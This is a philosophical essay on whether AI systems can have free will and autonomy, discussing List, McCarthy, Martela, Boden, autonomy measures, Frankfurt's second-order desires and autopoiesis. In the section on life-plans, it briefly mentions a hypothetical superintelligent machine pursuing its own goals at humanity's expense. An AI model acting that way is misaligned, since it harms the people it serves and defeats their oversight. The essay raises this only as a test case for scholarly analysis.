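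List claims less than the words "free will" may suggest. In his account, free will belongs to the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person rather than her brain. It doesn't require consciousness, and it isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, and he has argued that corporations do too.

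### One state with two futures

If an AI system runs on a deterministic algorithm, its state at any moment fixes what it does next, so it seems to have no alternatives. List answers that what is possible for the system depends on the level at which we describe it.

Suppose the system can be in either of two microstates, a1 and a2. The rules are:

a1 → B

a2 → C

Suppose a system always goes from microstate a1 to B and from microstate a2 to C. If we describe the system more coarsely, so that a1 and a2 both count as the macrostate A, then A can lead to either B or C, even though each microstate has only one possible future. In general, a macrostate X can lead to a macrostate Y if at least one microstate that realises X leads to a microstate that realises Y. So a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another without contradiction and without any random events.

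Anna is at a party, wondering whether to leave. Many arrangements of her neurons could realise that state of mind. Some may lead to her leaving and others to her staying, even if each arrangement has only one possible outcome. List holds that the alternatives relevant to free will are those at the level of Anna's state of mind, because that is the level at which we explain what people do.

An agent can be predictable and still have alternatives. List prefers not to drink alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink in any restaurant. He still thinks he chooses it and could order wine. His example is a good reason not to make unpredictability a condition of free will, as some writers on AI have done, because friends who predict his order from his tastes are relying on his making a choice.

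### Whether the openness is only ignorance

One objection is that whenever Anna's brain is in state A, it is also in either a1 or a2, and if it is in a1, she is going to leave. When we say that she might stay, we may only mean that we don't know which microstate she is in. In the same way, we can say that a coin under a cup might be heads when it is already tails.

List doesn't discuss the objection in these words, but his account implies a reply. Whether A can lead to C depends on A and the rules, not on what anybody knows. An observer who could see that Anna was in a1 would be certain that she was about to leave, but would still have to agree that her state of mind could have led to either outcome. List adds that the microstate is the wrong place to look for her options. If the best explanation of her behaviour describes an agent with two options, we have the same sort of reason to believe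 in them as we have to believe in gravity, and the underlying deterministic process is irrelevant.

List is right that the openness isn't ignorance, but the reply doesn't show that it is the kind of openness that choosing requires. A coin's being under a cup is also objectively compatible with both heads and tails. Even the bank's loan program has two possible futures if we describe its state only as "an application has arrived". Almost any system looks open under some coarse description, so the openness matters only if there is independent reason to treat that description as the relevant one.

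The toy system also raises a difficulty about control. Whether B or C follows depends on the difference between a1 and a2, which isn't part of Anna's state of mind. If she has the same beliefs and desires either way, nothing she believes or wants explains why she left instead of staying. Now suppose she has an excellent reason to leave, because the last train goes at eleven. Perhaps every arrangement of neurons that realises this state of mind leads to her leaving. A would then have only one future, and Anna would have no alternatives when her reasons were clearest.

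List's soft drink example has the same problem. On the toy model, he can order wine only if some microstate compatible with his present tastes would lead him to order it. There may be such a microstate, perhaps one involving a slip of the tongue, but we think he could have had wine because it was on the menu and he would have got it if he had wanted it. List could leave his tastes out of the macrostate, leaving only the restaurant and the menu. Both drinks would then be possible, but "he could have ordered wine" would mean little more than that he would have ordered it if his tastes had been different. Compatibilists have long said this without needing two levels.

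None of this would satisfy an incompatibilist. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, incompatibilists typically require the capacity to act otherwise while all the physical facts stay the same. In the toy system, that would mean going from a1 to C, which the rules forbid. List's account doesn't provide this capacity and isn't meant to. He thinks ordinary talk of choice never required it.

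### A program that compares its own options

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had another way of finding alternatives in a deterministic machine. To work out what one part of a larger machine can do, McCarthy (2000) imagines disconnecting the part's outputs and sending any signals we like in their place. The part can bring about any result that some sequence of these signals would produce.

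One of McCarthy's examples amounts to a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. A part P adds a number to it at every step, and P's rule is to add 2 at the first step, so the counter goes straight from 0 to 2. If P had added 1 instead, the counter would have shown 1. He concludes that P can make the counter show 1, but won't. Another part, Q, can also add to the counter, but nothing Q adds could make the counter show 1, because P's 2 always takes it past that number. P therefore has an option that Q lacks, even though both are equally deterministic.

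What a person can do then depends on where we make the cut. If we disconnect a man at the joints and allow any movement of his limbs, he can jump over a building. If we disconnect him at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he is too weak to jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned how. If we disconnect only whatever makes his decisions, he can't telephone the president's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought each of these senses of "can" was useful and none was the only correct one. This seems to explain List's remark about wine better than the two microstates do. List's body and his knowledge of restaurants allow him to order it, and only his preference stops him.

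McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, added a condition about what happens inside the system. A system has simple deterministic free will if one part of it works out the available actions and their consequences, and another part picks the action with the consequences it prefers. Write Result(x, s) for the situation that follows if the system does x in situation s. Faced with two actions x and y, it follows this rule:

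Choose x if it prefers Result(x, s) to Result(y, s); otherwise choose y.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he is certain to take the first. But the theory he uses to compare them covers both actions and their results without determining which he will take. A deterministic process therefore uses a nondeterministic theory as one of its parts.

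This answers the charge of ignorance better than List does. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could calculate a chess program's next move from the electronics. If they looked at how the program chooses between moving its rook and moving its bishop, they would find it working out what would happen after each move and comparing the two scores. A human opponent who says that the program might make either move is only admitting that she can't calculate as well as the Martians. But complete knowledge of the mechanism would not remove the alternatives, because the program's comparison of them is part of that mechanism.

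An incompatibilist will say that the program was never really going to take the option it rejected. That is true, and McCarthy didn't deny it. He allowed that some philosophers would call this "imitation free will". But his account shows that considering alternatives can be a real part of what a deterministic system does. The Watt governor doesn't consider alternatives, because it has no representation of what would happen if it left the valve open.

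### Thermostats and chess programs

A common complaint about the intentional stance is that it lets very simple things count as agents. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C, believes that it is colder and chooses to switch on the heating. List replies that we should credit a system with free will only if describing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat is easy to understand as a mechanical device, so we gain nothing by attributing beliefs to it.

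He says the same of a chess computer. One can describe it as a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position on the board, without mentioning goals or options. McCarthy disagrees, arguing that chess programs have free will in his limited sense because they compare the consequences of different moves.

McCarthy has the stronger case, at least about choosing. He compares two programs for noughts and crosses that make the same moves. One considers each possible move and its consequences, while the other looks up its move in a table. List's description in terms of a fixed rule fits both programs, but only because it ignores how they arrive at their moves. McCarthy says that the first program has simple deterministic free will and the second has none. Ken Thompson had already built programs of the second kind for chess endings with five pieces or fewer, though a table for the full game would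 be impossibly large.

McCarthy's criterion concerns structure, but behaviour can provide evidence about that structure. He proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to release a treat, which bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two positions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If the ape learned with 32 of them and then chose correctly with the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was working out where the treat would go. An ape that had only memorised the first 32 arrangements would do no better than chance on the new ones.

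List's standard also has the weakness that it depends on who is doing the explaining. He says that an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without referring to goals is practically infeasible. But what is infeasible for us might be easy for McCarthy's Martians, and a machine shouldn't lose its free will because someone builds better instruments for studying it. List can reply that infeasibility is only evidence of agency, but then he has to say what agency would consist in if we no longer needed goals to explain the system.

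### Language-model agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist, argues that some AI systems already meet List's conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his 2025 study of Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", an imaginary killer drone with abilities like those of today's drones. Martela concludes that we have to assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them, and he extends this to current language-model agents in general.

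His abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, describes systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. They set their own goals, break them into steps and change tactics in response to what happens. This fits McCarthy's condition too, provided the planning involves comparing possible actions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* reports his view that having alternatives doesn't require an escape from causality, only inner mechanisms such as deliberation and foresight that give a system several real options.

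Martela calls this "functional" free will, to distinguish it from "physical" free will. List agrees with much of his argument but rejects the distinction, because it suggests that the functional kind is second best. In List's view, free will is not a physical property, even in people.

Voyager is better evidence for Martela's conclusion than Spitenik, because Spitenik is an imaginary drone with whatever abilities its author gives it. Martela also relies heavily on observing systems from the outside, because he holds that we can never observe anything from the inside. Engineers can record a network's internal states, so this isn't true of mechanism, though it may be true of experience. McCarthy's two programs for noughts and crosses behave identically, so outside observation alone would never reveal that only one of them compares its options.

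Keshet thinks that even comparing options isn't enough. Some reasoning models produce several answers and then choose the most frequent one or the one with the best score. He calls this statistical selection rather than deliberation, because the model doesn't recognise the candidates as competing reasons or endorse any of them as its own conclusion. He is right that counting how often each answer appears isn't weighing reasons. But a model that rejects a plan because it predicts that the plan would delete the user's files is responding to a consideration against the plan, whether or not it endorses anything in Keshet's sense. List and McCarthy require only this much. Keshet is asking for what moral responsibility requires, and List and McCarthy both treat responsibility as a further question.

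Another objection is that these systems only act when someone tells them to. Sven Nyholm wrote in 2018 that we should see machines such as self-driving cars as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, not as acting on their own. List answers that a system can exercise free will while it is active, even if it needs a prompt to begin, and compares it to an animal that hibernates. He adds that some tasks last a long time. For example, a drone might guard a coast for months and deal with threats that nobody had described to it in advance.

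The reply works because the objection is about operational autonomy. A shop assistant who waits for customers still makes choices when one comes in. But Nyholm's point about collaboration still matters for who is responsible for the result, particularly with a military drone. Martela suggests that as AI agents gain freedom, moral responsibility may move from the developers to the agents themselves. His argument doesn't support this, since he agrees that free will isn't enough for responsibility.

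### Whether a free choice needs alternatives at all

The dispute about A and its two futures would matter much less if people could choose freely without alternatives. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be morally responsible for an act even if he could not have done otherwise. In a typical version of his case, a schemer wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will force the vote if Jones shows any sign of deciding differently. Jones votes for the candidate for his own reasons, and the device does nothing. He couldn't have voted any other way, but he seems as responsible for his vote as anyone else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the question Frankfurt raised as one of the two that dominate the present debate on free will.

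In some of his work, Dennett also held that an act can be free even if the agent had no alternative. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly refused to renounce his criticisms of the Church by saying "Here I stand; I can do no other". We still regard this as a free act. List replies that Luther was able to recant but couldn't do so without betraying his values. McCarthy's different senses of "can" support List here, since Luther was able to speak and knew the words he would have had to say.

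This reply doesn't help with Jones, because the device would have stopped him from voting differently. A defender of alternatives can say that Jones could still have begun to decide differently, which would have triggered the device. But it is hard to see why his responsibility should depend on such a small alternative. If the schemer's device could somehow have acted before Jones began to waver, but never had to, Jones would still have voted for his own reasons.

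Almost 60 per cent of the professional philosophers in a recent survey that List cites described themselves as compatibilists. His starting point is therefore common, but some of these philosophers side with Frankfurt, while others, like List, hold that an agent must have alternatives. If Frankfurt is right, Anna doesn't need two possible futures at any level of description. It is enough that she left for her own reasons, and a machine with only one possible future could meet the same condition if its reasons were its own.

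## How self-government could be built from control structures

If a machine can choose freely by acting for its own reasons, something must make those reasons its own. One group of philosophers and AI researchers tries to explain this by studying what controls the machine's behaviour. A Watt governor controls an engine's speed but not itself, because an engineer decides what speed it should hold. Wheeler takes self-government in a machine to mean control over itself, or over some part of what it does. Control comes in degrees, so on this view autonomy does too. A complete mechanistic explanation then doesn't threaten autonomy, because we would use it to find out how much control a system has over itself. The hard question is whether engineers could build up to reflective autonomy from simpler kinds of control.

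### The ant and the planning robot

In 1969 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, explained an ant's crooked path home as a series of simple, immediate reactions to the ground, such as turning when it meets a pebble or a twig. He concluded from experiments and computer models of chess, arithmetic and typing that cues in the environment also trigger much of human thought and skill. Boden points out that this is close to Skinner's view. If the ground determines every turn, the ant seems to have very little autonomy, and people may not have much more if Simon was right about them.

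Most early AI robots planned their movements in advance and then carried them out, in laboratory worlds with flat floors, simple shapes and no shadows. An unexpected detail could stop such a robot or leave it repeating a useless movement. Some researchers therefore gave up detailed planning and built robots whose physical structure made them react appropriately to whatever they met, rather like Simon's ant. They called these robots autonomous agents, and regarded a robot that carries out a plan imposed by its programmers as only a puppet.

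One intuition is that a system loses autonomy when its surroundings drive it, and the opposite intuition is that it loses autonomy when a plan drives it. Boden thinks we can accept both, because autonomy has several dimensions. A tourist who goes wherever the crowd pushes him isn't choosing his route, and neither is one who keeps to a printed itinerary even when a museum on it has closed. A tourist who remembers the city from earlier visits, makes her own plan and changes it when it rains has more control over her day than either of them.

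Boden names three dimensions:

- History: how far a system's response depends on inner mechanisms that its own past has shaped, and not just on its present surroundings.
- Self-generation: how far the system generated the mechanisms that control it, instead of having them imposed from outside.
- Reflection: how far the system can reflect on those mechanisms and change them selectively, to suit the problem at hand or its wider interests.

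None of these requires independence from the environment. Wheeler describes a footballer who can't control the wind but allows for it, or even uses it, when he takes a free kick. Wheeler also says a sensible agent would sometimes want its surroundings to control it. Someone who jumps out of the way of a car reacts as directly as the ant does, and would be worse off if she stopped to think.

Boden distinguishes self-generation from history, although learning also changes a system from within, because a designer can specify in advance what a system will learn. Her examples of self-generation are outcomes that no one specified. In one experiment, researchers used simulated evolution to adjust the network controlling an insect-like robot with both eyes and whiskers. When the task didn't require whiskers, the network sometimes lost its connections to them and used the spare units for the eyes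 instead. The researchers chose the task but didn't design that arrangement.

Many people think conscious deliberation is the most important part of human autonomy. Boden accepts this for the sake of argument, although she mentions evidence that conscious thought affects behaviour less than we suppose, and notes that we often take spontaneity as a sign of freedom. In 1993 she thought artificial ants and neural networks could not help explain deliberation. She thought the best models were older planning programs, which worked on a problem at several levels, because deliberation seemed to need a sequence of steps. Today's reasoning models are neural networks that write out such a sequence, so the two approaches are closer than they were then.

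### Four systems on three dimensions

The table places four systems on Boden's dimensions. The language-model agent is a kind used in 2026 that keeps notes between tasks and reviews its own work.

| System | History | Self-generation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None: it responds to the present temperature | None: a designer built it and someone else sets the target | None |
| Simulated flock | Very little: it learns nothing | The flock's movements emerge, but a programmer wrote each bird's rules | None |
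| Planning program | Some: it follows a plan it made earlier | Little: it makes plans by a method that programmers wrote | Some: it can replace a part of the plan that fails |
| Language-model agent | Considerable: its notes affect later work | Mixed: nobody wrote its inner mechanisms by hand, but people chose its training and usually its task | Considerable for its plans, little for its main goal |

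The thermostat ranks last on every dimension, but there is no obvious way to rank the flock against the planning program. Boden says autonomy increases with all three dimensions but doesn't say how much reflection would make up for a lack of self-generation.

The flock also shows a weakness in the idea of self-generation. "Self-generated" suggests that a self already exists to do the generating, whereas emergence only means that nobody specified the result. No rule specifies that the flock should part around a building, so in a sense the flock generates this behaviour itself. Boden adds that if creatures could perceive the flock as a whole and respond to it, further levels of behaviour might emerge, each making the influence of the surroundings less direct. But a traffic jam also emerges without anyone planning it, and it doesn't govern itself. Wheeler makes the same point about self-organising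 chemical reactions and slime moulds, and concludes that self-organisation isn't sufficient for an agent's autonomy.

The language-model agent's place on the history dimension depends on when its history begins. If its training counts, nearly everything it can do comes from its past. But Boden values history partly because it makes individuals different from one another, and thousands of copies of a model can share the same training, so only their later experience gives them this individuality. For example, a copy that has kept a bakery's accounts for a month may treat an invoice differently from one that has kept a law firm's, because their notes differ. As for reflection, the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had the means to direct themselves but hardly ever used them.

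People can also be capable of directing themselves but be prevented from doing so. Boden quotes interviews that Studs Terkel published in 1974, in which American workers in very different jobs all said "I'm a robot". A spot welder can reflect on his life as well as anyone, but his job doesn't let him act on his conclusions. Boden says inhuman working conditions, not any scientific explanation of their minds, had reduced these workers' autonomy.

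### Measuring autonomy in bits

In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues tentatively proposed measuring autonomy by how much knowing a system's present state helps us predict its next state, once we already know what its environment has been doing.

The measure uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

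H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Sₙ be the system's state at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. The autonomy of the system, taking into account the environment's present state and its m previous states, is

Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The first term is our uncertainty about the system's next state when we know only the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains when we also know the system's present state. The difference between them measures how much the system itself contributes to its next state.

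A doorbell is either ringing or silent, and at each step it copies the state its button had at the step before. If we know the button's earlier state, we know what the bell will do, so both terms are 0 and the bell has 0 bits of autonomy. A bicycle light switches between on and off at every step, and a coin toss decided its starting state. Knowing about the traffic doesn't help us predict whether the light will be on next, so the first term is 1 bit. If we also know the light's present state, we know its next one, so the second term is 0. The light therefore has 1 bit of autonomy, the most a two-state device can have.

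So the bicycle light gets the highest possible score on this measure, but it isn't an agent. It has no goal, and it would blink the same way whatever happened around it. It is active without any input, a feature that Bechtel and Abrahamsen stress in living mechanisms, but it doesn't use its activity for anything. The measure shows how far a system's own state determines what happens next, but not whether the system pursues a goal, responds sensibly to its surroundings or can change the rule it follows.

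Bertschinger and colleagues describe other limits. Their measure works well when the system can't influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment and measuring only how much the present state tells us about the next one. In symbols this is I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ). The two measures give different answers for some very simple devices:

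| Device | Bits, given the environment | Bits, ignoring the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell, with the button pressed at random | 0 | 0 |
| Doorbell, with the button pressed at every other step | 0 | 1 |
| Blinking bicycle light | 1 | 1 |
| Blinking light beside a mirror that counts as its environment | 0 | 1 |
| Desk lamp that changes whenever someone presses its button, with random presses | 1 | 0 |

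When someone presses the doorbell at every other step, the doorbell's present state predicts its next one, but only because the person is so regular. Taking the environment into account rightly removes this false autonomy. But it also makes the light seem less autonomous than it is, because the mirror shows whether the light is on. Anyone who knows what is in the mirror can predict the next blink without looking at the light, so the first measure falls to 0 even though the light works just as before.

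Bertschinger and colleagues handle cases like the mirror by defining a causal version of the measure for systems whose structure we know. In principle, one can cover the mirror, switch the light on or off by hand, and see what the light does next. The light still changes its state, so the changes are attributed to the light rather than the mirror.

The desk lamp is a harder case because its next state depends on both its present state and the button, and we can't predict it from either one alone. The first measure gives the lamp one bit of autonomy even though a person decides every change, and the second gives it none. Bertschinger and colleagues say such cases remain a problem even for the causal version, because we can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. Nearly everything interesting an agent does depends on both in this way. Anna, for example, leaves the party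 because of what she wants and what the clock shows.

The score also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that neither measure can go down when we include more of the environment in the system. If we count the regular button-presser as part of the doorbell, the first measure rises from 0 to 1. Krakauer and colleagues propose using this result to look for natural boundaries, by enlarging the system until adding more no longer helps us predict its future. Including a person's metabolism would improve our predictions of what the person does, but including a second person's limbs probably would not. They acknowledge that the approach is general because it leaves out mechanism.

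### Whether memory counts as autonomy

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021), Albantakis tested these measures on simulated agents. Each agent had a neural network with at most four units between its sensors and its motors. The networks evolved to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easy version of the task, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the harder version, the meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so the best strategy was to find out which symbol meant left and remember it. Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times for each version. The final agent completed every path in all 50 runs of the easy version and in 31 runs of the harder one.

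She then calculated the successful agents' autonomy, using the last four states of their sensors as the environment. It was close to 0 bits in the easy version and about 1 bit in the harder one, which is the amount an agent needs to record whether a symbol means left or right. Agents that did the same task had very similar scores even when their networks were connected quite differently. A causal version of the measure, which covers every state an agent could be in, varied much more between agents. Albantakis concludes that two systems that behave the same way can have very different degrees of autonomy. McCarthy's two programs for noughts and crosses suggested the same thing about choice.

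The agents' extra bit came from the environment, since each agent had learned the symbol's meaning during the trial. Albantakis suspects that the bit might disappear if the calculation went back more than four steps, because the sensor records would then include the moment when the agent learned the meaning. With a long enough record, the measure might pick up only random noise inside the system.

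This puts the measure in conflict with Boden's history dimension. Boden would say that the woman who remembers the city has more autonomy because her past has shaped how she responds to it. Under the measure with a long record, her memories came from the environment, so we should subtract them. Boden (2008) warned in *Autonomy: What is it?* that attempts to clarify the concept might be inconsistent with one another, as these two are. Boden's dimension seems closer to what we mean by self-government, because subtracting everything that people have learned would exclude an experienced doctor's judgment but fully count a random twitch of her hand. Albantakis also thinks that we shouldn't discount memory altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

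### A life-plan of one's own

Wheeler treats Boden's dimensions as the axes of an "autonomy space", but he doesn't think a system that ranks high on all three would be fully autonomous. His test case is the fear that a superintelligent machine might develop its own goals and pursue them at our expense. Such a machine would have to arrive at its own life-plan and change it in the light of experience and evidence, which requires more than a personal history and some ability to revise its methods. Wheeler thinks Boden's account hints at this requirement but doesn't explain how a system could meet it.

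The language-model agent in the table shows what he means. It may spend a day revising its approach to a software fault, but after repairing it, the agent has no plan for the next day unless someone gives it one. A nurse who decides after ten years to become a gardener is revising something much larger, and her decision will affect which problems she faces.

Wheeler suggests that even this kind of revision could be mechanical. He draws on work by Fay Niker, Peter Reiner and Gidon Felsen, who start from the idea that a person has a governing set of "pro-attitudes", such as values and higher-order desires. They argue that the brain could add to this set by Bayesian inference, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence. If V is a hypothesis and e is the evidence, the rule is

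P(V | e) = P(e | V) P(V) / P(e)

Suppose the nurse is 80 per cent confident that nursing is the right life for her, and then has a miserable year. She thinks such a year had a probability of 0.2 if nursing was right for her and 0.6 if it was not. Her confidence should fall to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12), or about 57 per cent. After another year like it, her confidence should be about 31 per cent, and she might well start looking at courses in another field. A computer could easily do this calculation, and AI researchers have used the method for decades.

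This makes revising values look less mysterious, but the calculation needs probabilities to start from. The nurse treats her misery as evidence against nursing. Someone who thought a good life consists in sacrifice might consider a miserable year equally likely whether or not nursing was right for him, and then the same rule would leave his confidence at 80 per cent. So Bayesian inference can revise a value only by relying on some other standard for what counts as evidence against it. The nurse could question that standard too, but only by relying on another. Wheeler says we would need an account of the self to explain what makes a life-plan the agent's own, and he leaves open whether the agent would have to be conscious.

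### Wanting to want something

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) uses second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, to account for what makes a motive one's own. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire, but he doesn't want his will to be any different. Someone who does want a particular desire to be his will has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, and Frankfurt thinks that only beings with second-order volitions are persons.

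Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always loses. He has sided with his desire to stop, so the craving moves him against his will. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also want to stop, but he doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He couldn't resist the drug if he tried, but Frankfurt says he takes it freely because he has made the desire his own.

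A wanton can be highly intelligent. Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason carefully about how to get what he wants and never consider whether his desires are worth having. This describes the language-model agent in the table quite well, if we grant that it has desires at all. It revises its plans, but it doesn't evaluate whether to want the software repaired. Improving its planning would make it more intelligent, but it would still be a wanton.

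Frankfurt's theory doesn't require a gap in the chain of causes, because he thinks causes beyond a person's control could determine that the person has a free will. He contrasts his view with Roderick Chisholm's, which holds that a free agent causes some event in the brain that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt replies that Chisholm's view gives us no reason to deny that a rabbit has the same power when it moves its leg, and no reason to care about having it. The unwilling addict lacks a will that matches his second-order volition, and an uncaused event in his brain wouldn't necessarily give him one.

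### Layers of control and the question of the top layer

Engineers could try to build something like Frankfurt's hierarchy. Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, proposes a design for a human-like agent that has many changing motives and lives in a world it can only partly predict. The design combines reactive, deliberative and "meta-management" mechanisms with one or more alarm systems. In a delivery robot, a reactive mechanism would make the robot swerve when a child runs in front of it. A deliberative mechanism would compare possible routes before the robot set off. Meta-management would monitor the deliberation and might stop it after ten minutes of comparing routes that differ by a few seconds. An alarm could interrupt everything if the battery caught fire.

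Nothing here is mysterious, and each layer gives the robot a kind of control it would otherwise lack. But meta-management isn't yet what Frankfurt had in mind, because even a wanton could monitor its own thinking just to get what it wants sooner. The engineers would have to add a mechanism that assesses the robot's goals and can reject them. Suppose this mechanism scores each goal against a list of standards and drops any goal that scores badly. The robot might then refuse to deliver fireworks to a school. It would have a rudimentary form of reflective autonomy, but the engineers wrote the list. They could add a layer that reviews the list, but that layer would need standards too. However many layers they build, no other layer will have reviewed the top one.

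Gary Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt's account of people in *Free Agency* (1975). He points out that a second-order volition is just another desire, so if a man's desires conflict, a desire about them only adds one more to the conflict. He might be a wanton about his second-order volitions, and not care which of them prevails. Moving to a third order would raise the same question.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A woman who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her desire to concentrate on her work need not ask whether she wants to want this, because she has decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it seems to mean only that she refuses to consider higher-order desires. He adds that if decisive commitment is what makes a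 desire her own, she could just as well commit herself directly to working, and the hierarchy would be unnecessary.

This criticism seems right. A mechanism's position above another shows what it can monitor or change, but gives us no special reason to treat its decisions as those of the whole system. For example, a spam filter can sit above an email program and delete half of the program's incoming messages, but nobody thinks the filter is the program's true self.

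Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and aims that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. She acts freely when these judgments move her, and unfreely otherwise. For example, a woman brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may see no reason to stay in her marriage and still feel a strong aversion to leaving. The aversion isn't one of her values, even though it sounds like a moral principle, because her own judgment doesn't support it. Watson thinks that a person can reject any of her values on the basis of the others, but can't reject all of them at once, because she would then have no standpoint from which to judge anything.

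A robot could revise its own standards without a highest layer or an infinite stack of reviewers. It could use most of its standards to assess one of them, then later use the revised set to assess another, just as a club can amend its rules by following the rules it has. But the robot's initial standards would come from its designers or its training. Watson admitted in his introduction to the 1982 collection *Free Will* that a similar problem affects both Frankfurt's theory and his own. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might act on exactly the values they hold and the desires they want to have.

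People don't choose their first standards either. The nurse learned from her parents that misery counts against a career, long before she could have questioned it. So if unchosen first standards ruled out self-government, they would rule it out in people as well as in robots. Conditioning by a state may still differ from an ordinary upbringing, and whether imposed goals can become one's own depends partly on that difference. But the difference can't be the number of layers of review, since the citizens of *Brave New World* have as many as anyone else. Those who think a robot's standards could never really be its own therefore need some other difference between robots and people. Some point to the nurse's body, which, unlike the robot's, continually produces and maintains itself.

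## The view that only self-producing systems act for themselves

Some biologists and philosophers think that only a system that keeps rebuilding itself, as a living body does, can act for itself. Boden counted a system as more autonomous if it had generated its own control mechanisms, but these writers also require it to generate its own parts. Most of them start from a single cell because it has no brain or upbringing to complicate the question.

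### How a cell makes itself

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) describes three processes that a free-living cell has to carry out at once. It makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids from food. It folds and assembles them into working parts, which succeeds only if the fluid inside the cell has the right chemistry. It maintains that chemistry by moving nutrients and salts in, and waste out, through its membrane. The membrane and its transport proteins are among the parts the cell makes and assembles, so if any of these processes stops, the others soon stop as well. Maturana and Varela called this kind of self-production "autopoiesis".

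Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, borrows an exact definition of such a circle from Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel. A set of chemical reactions qualifies if it meets two conditions. Some molecule in the system must catalyse (speed up) each reaction, and the reactions must be able to build all their products from food that the surroundings supply. Suppose the food consists of two simple molecules, a and b, and there are two reactions:

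a + b → ab, catalysed by aab

a + ab → aab, catalysed by ab

Each reaction makes the catalyst for the other, and both products come from a and b. Only aab speeds up the reaction that makes ab, and ab is the raw material for aab. The set therefore makes all of its molecules except its food, a and b. A cell does this with far more reactions, and it also makes the membrane that holds them together.

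A candle flame keeps itself going too, by melting the wax it burns. Jaeger distinguishes it from a cell because a cell uses energy to build things, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct how it will use energy next. The flame depends on a wick that someone put there.

This account is compatible with mechanism, since it explains the cell by its parts, what they do and how they are organised. In a 2007 paper on mental mechanisms and moral agency, Bechtel and Abrahamsen used self-maintenance to answer humanist critics who thought that mechanistic explanations of the mind leave no room for moral agents. A watch can lie in a drawer for a year and still work, but most organisms would fall apart if they stopped working for that long. An organism therefore has to stay active, and it needs mechanisms that control its activity. Bechtel and Abrahamsen gave mental mechanisms this role, and added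 that people develop a concept of themselves as moral agents. Bechtel's 2008 book *Mental Mechanisms* applies the argument to freedom and dignity.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, are warier of mechanistic explanation because they doubt that we can take organisms apart as we do machines. Biologists often describe a bacterium's swimming as the result of a chain of reactions from a receptor to the flagellum, the tail that drives it. But the state of the cell's metabolism changes how the chain responds to the same stimulus, so Potter and Mitchell conclude that the whole bacterium causes the swimming. This is a good argument against explaining the swimming by that chain alone, but it doesn't count against explaining the bacterium mechanistically, since a mechanistic explanation can include the effect of metabolism on the chain.

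### From keeping going to having something at stake

A bacterium lasts only because it keeps working, unlike a rock, which lasts because it is hard and hardly anything reacts with it. Some things in the bacterium's surroundings therefore help it to continue and others would end it. Sugar feeds it, for example, while certain poisons break down its membrane. This standard of what is good or bad for the bacterium follows from how it is organised, whereas somebody has to decide that 20°C is the right temperature for a thermostat. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it regulates its dealings with its surroundings by its own standard, which is what defenders of the view mean by acting for itself. The philosopher Hans Jonas called its condition "needful freedom", meaning that it has some control over what happens to it but can never stop needing things.

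The doubtful step in the argument is the inference that whatever would end a system is bad for it. Running out of wax ends a candle flame, but nobody thinks this is bad for the flame. A defender can reply that a flame does nothing to find more wax. That explains why the flame is not an agent, but not why continuing to exist should count as good for any system.

The answer depends on what "good for" means. If it means only "helps the system to keep going", then it is a biological fact that sugar is good for a bacterium, and the bacterium has a standard that no designer or observer gave it. If it means that the outcome matters to the bacterium, the argument is incomplete without something more, perhaps experience. Jaeger writes of the transition "from matter to mattering", but he also says that a single cell has no cognition or mental representations, so his account supports only the weaker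 meaning.

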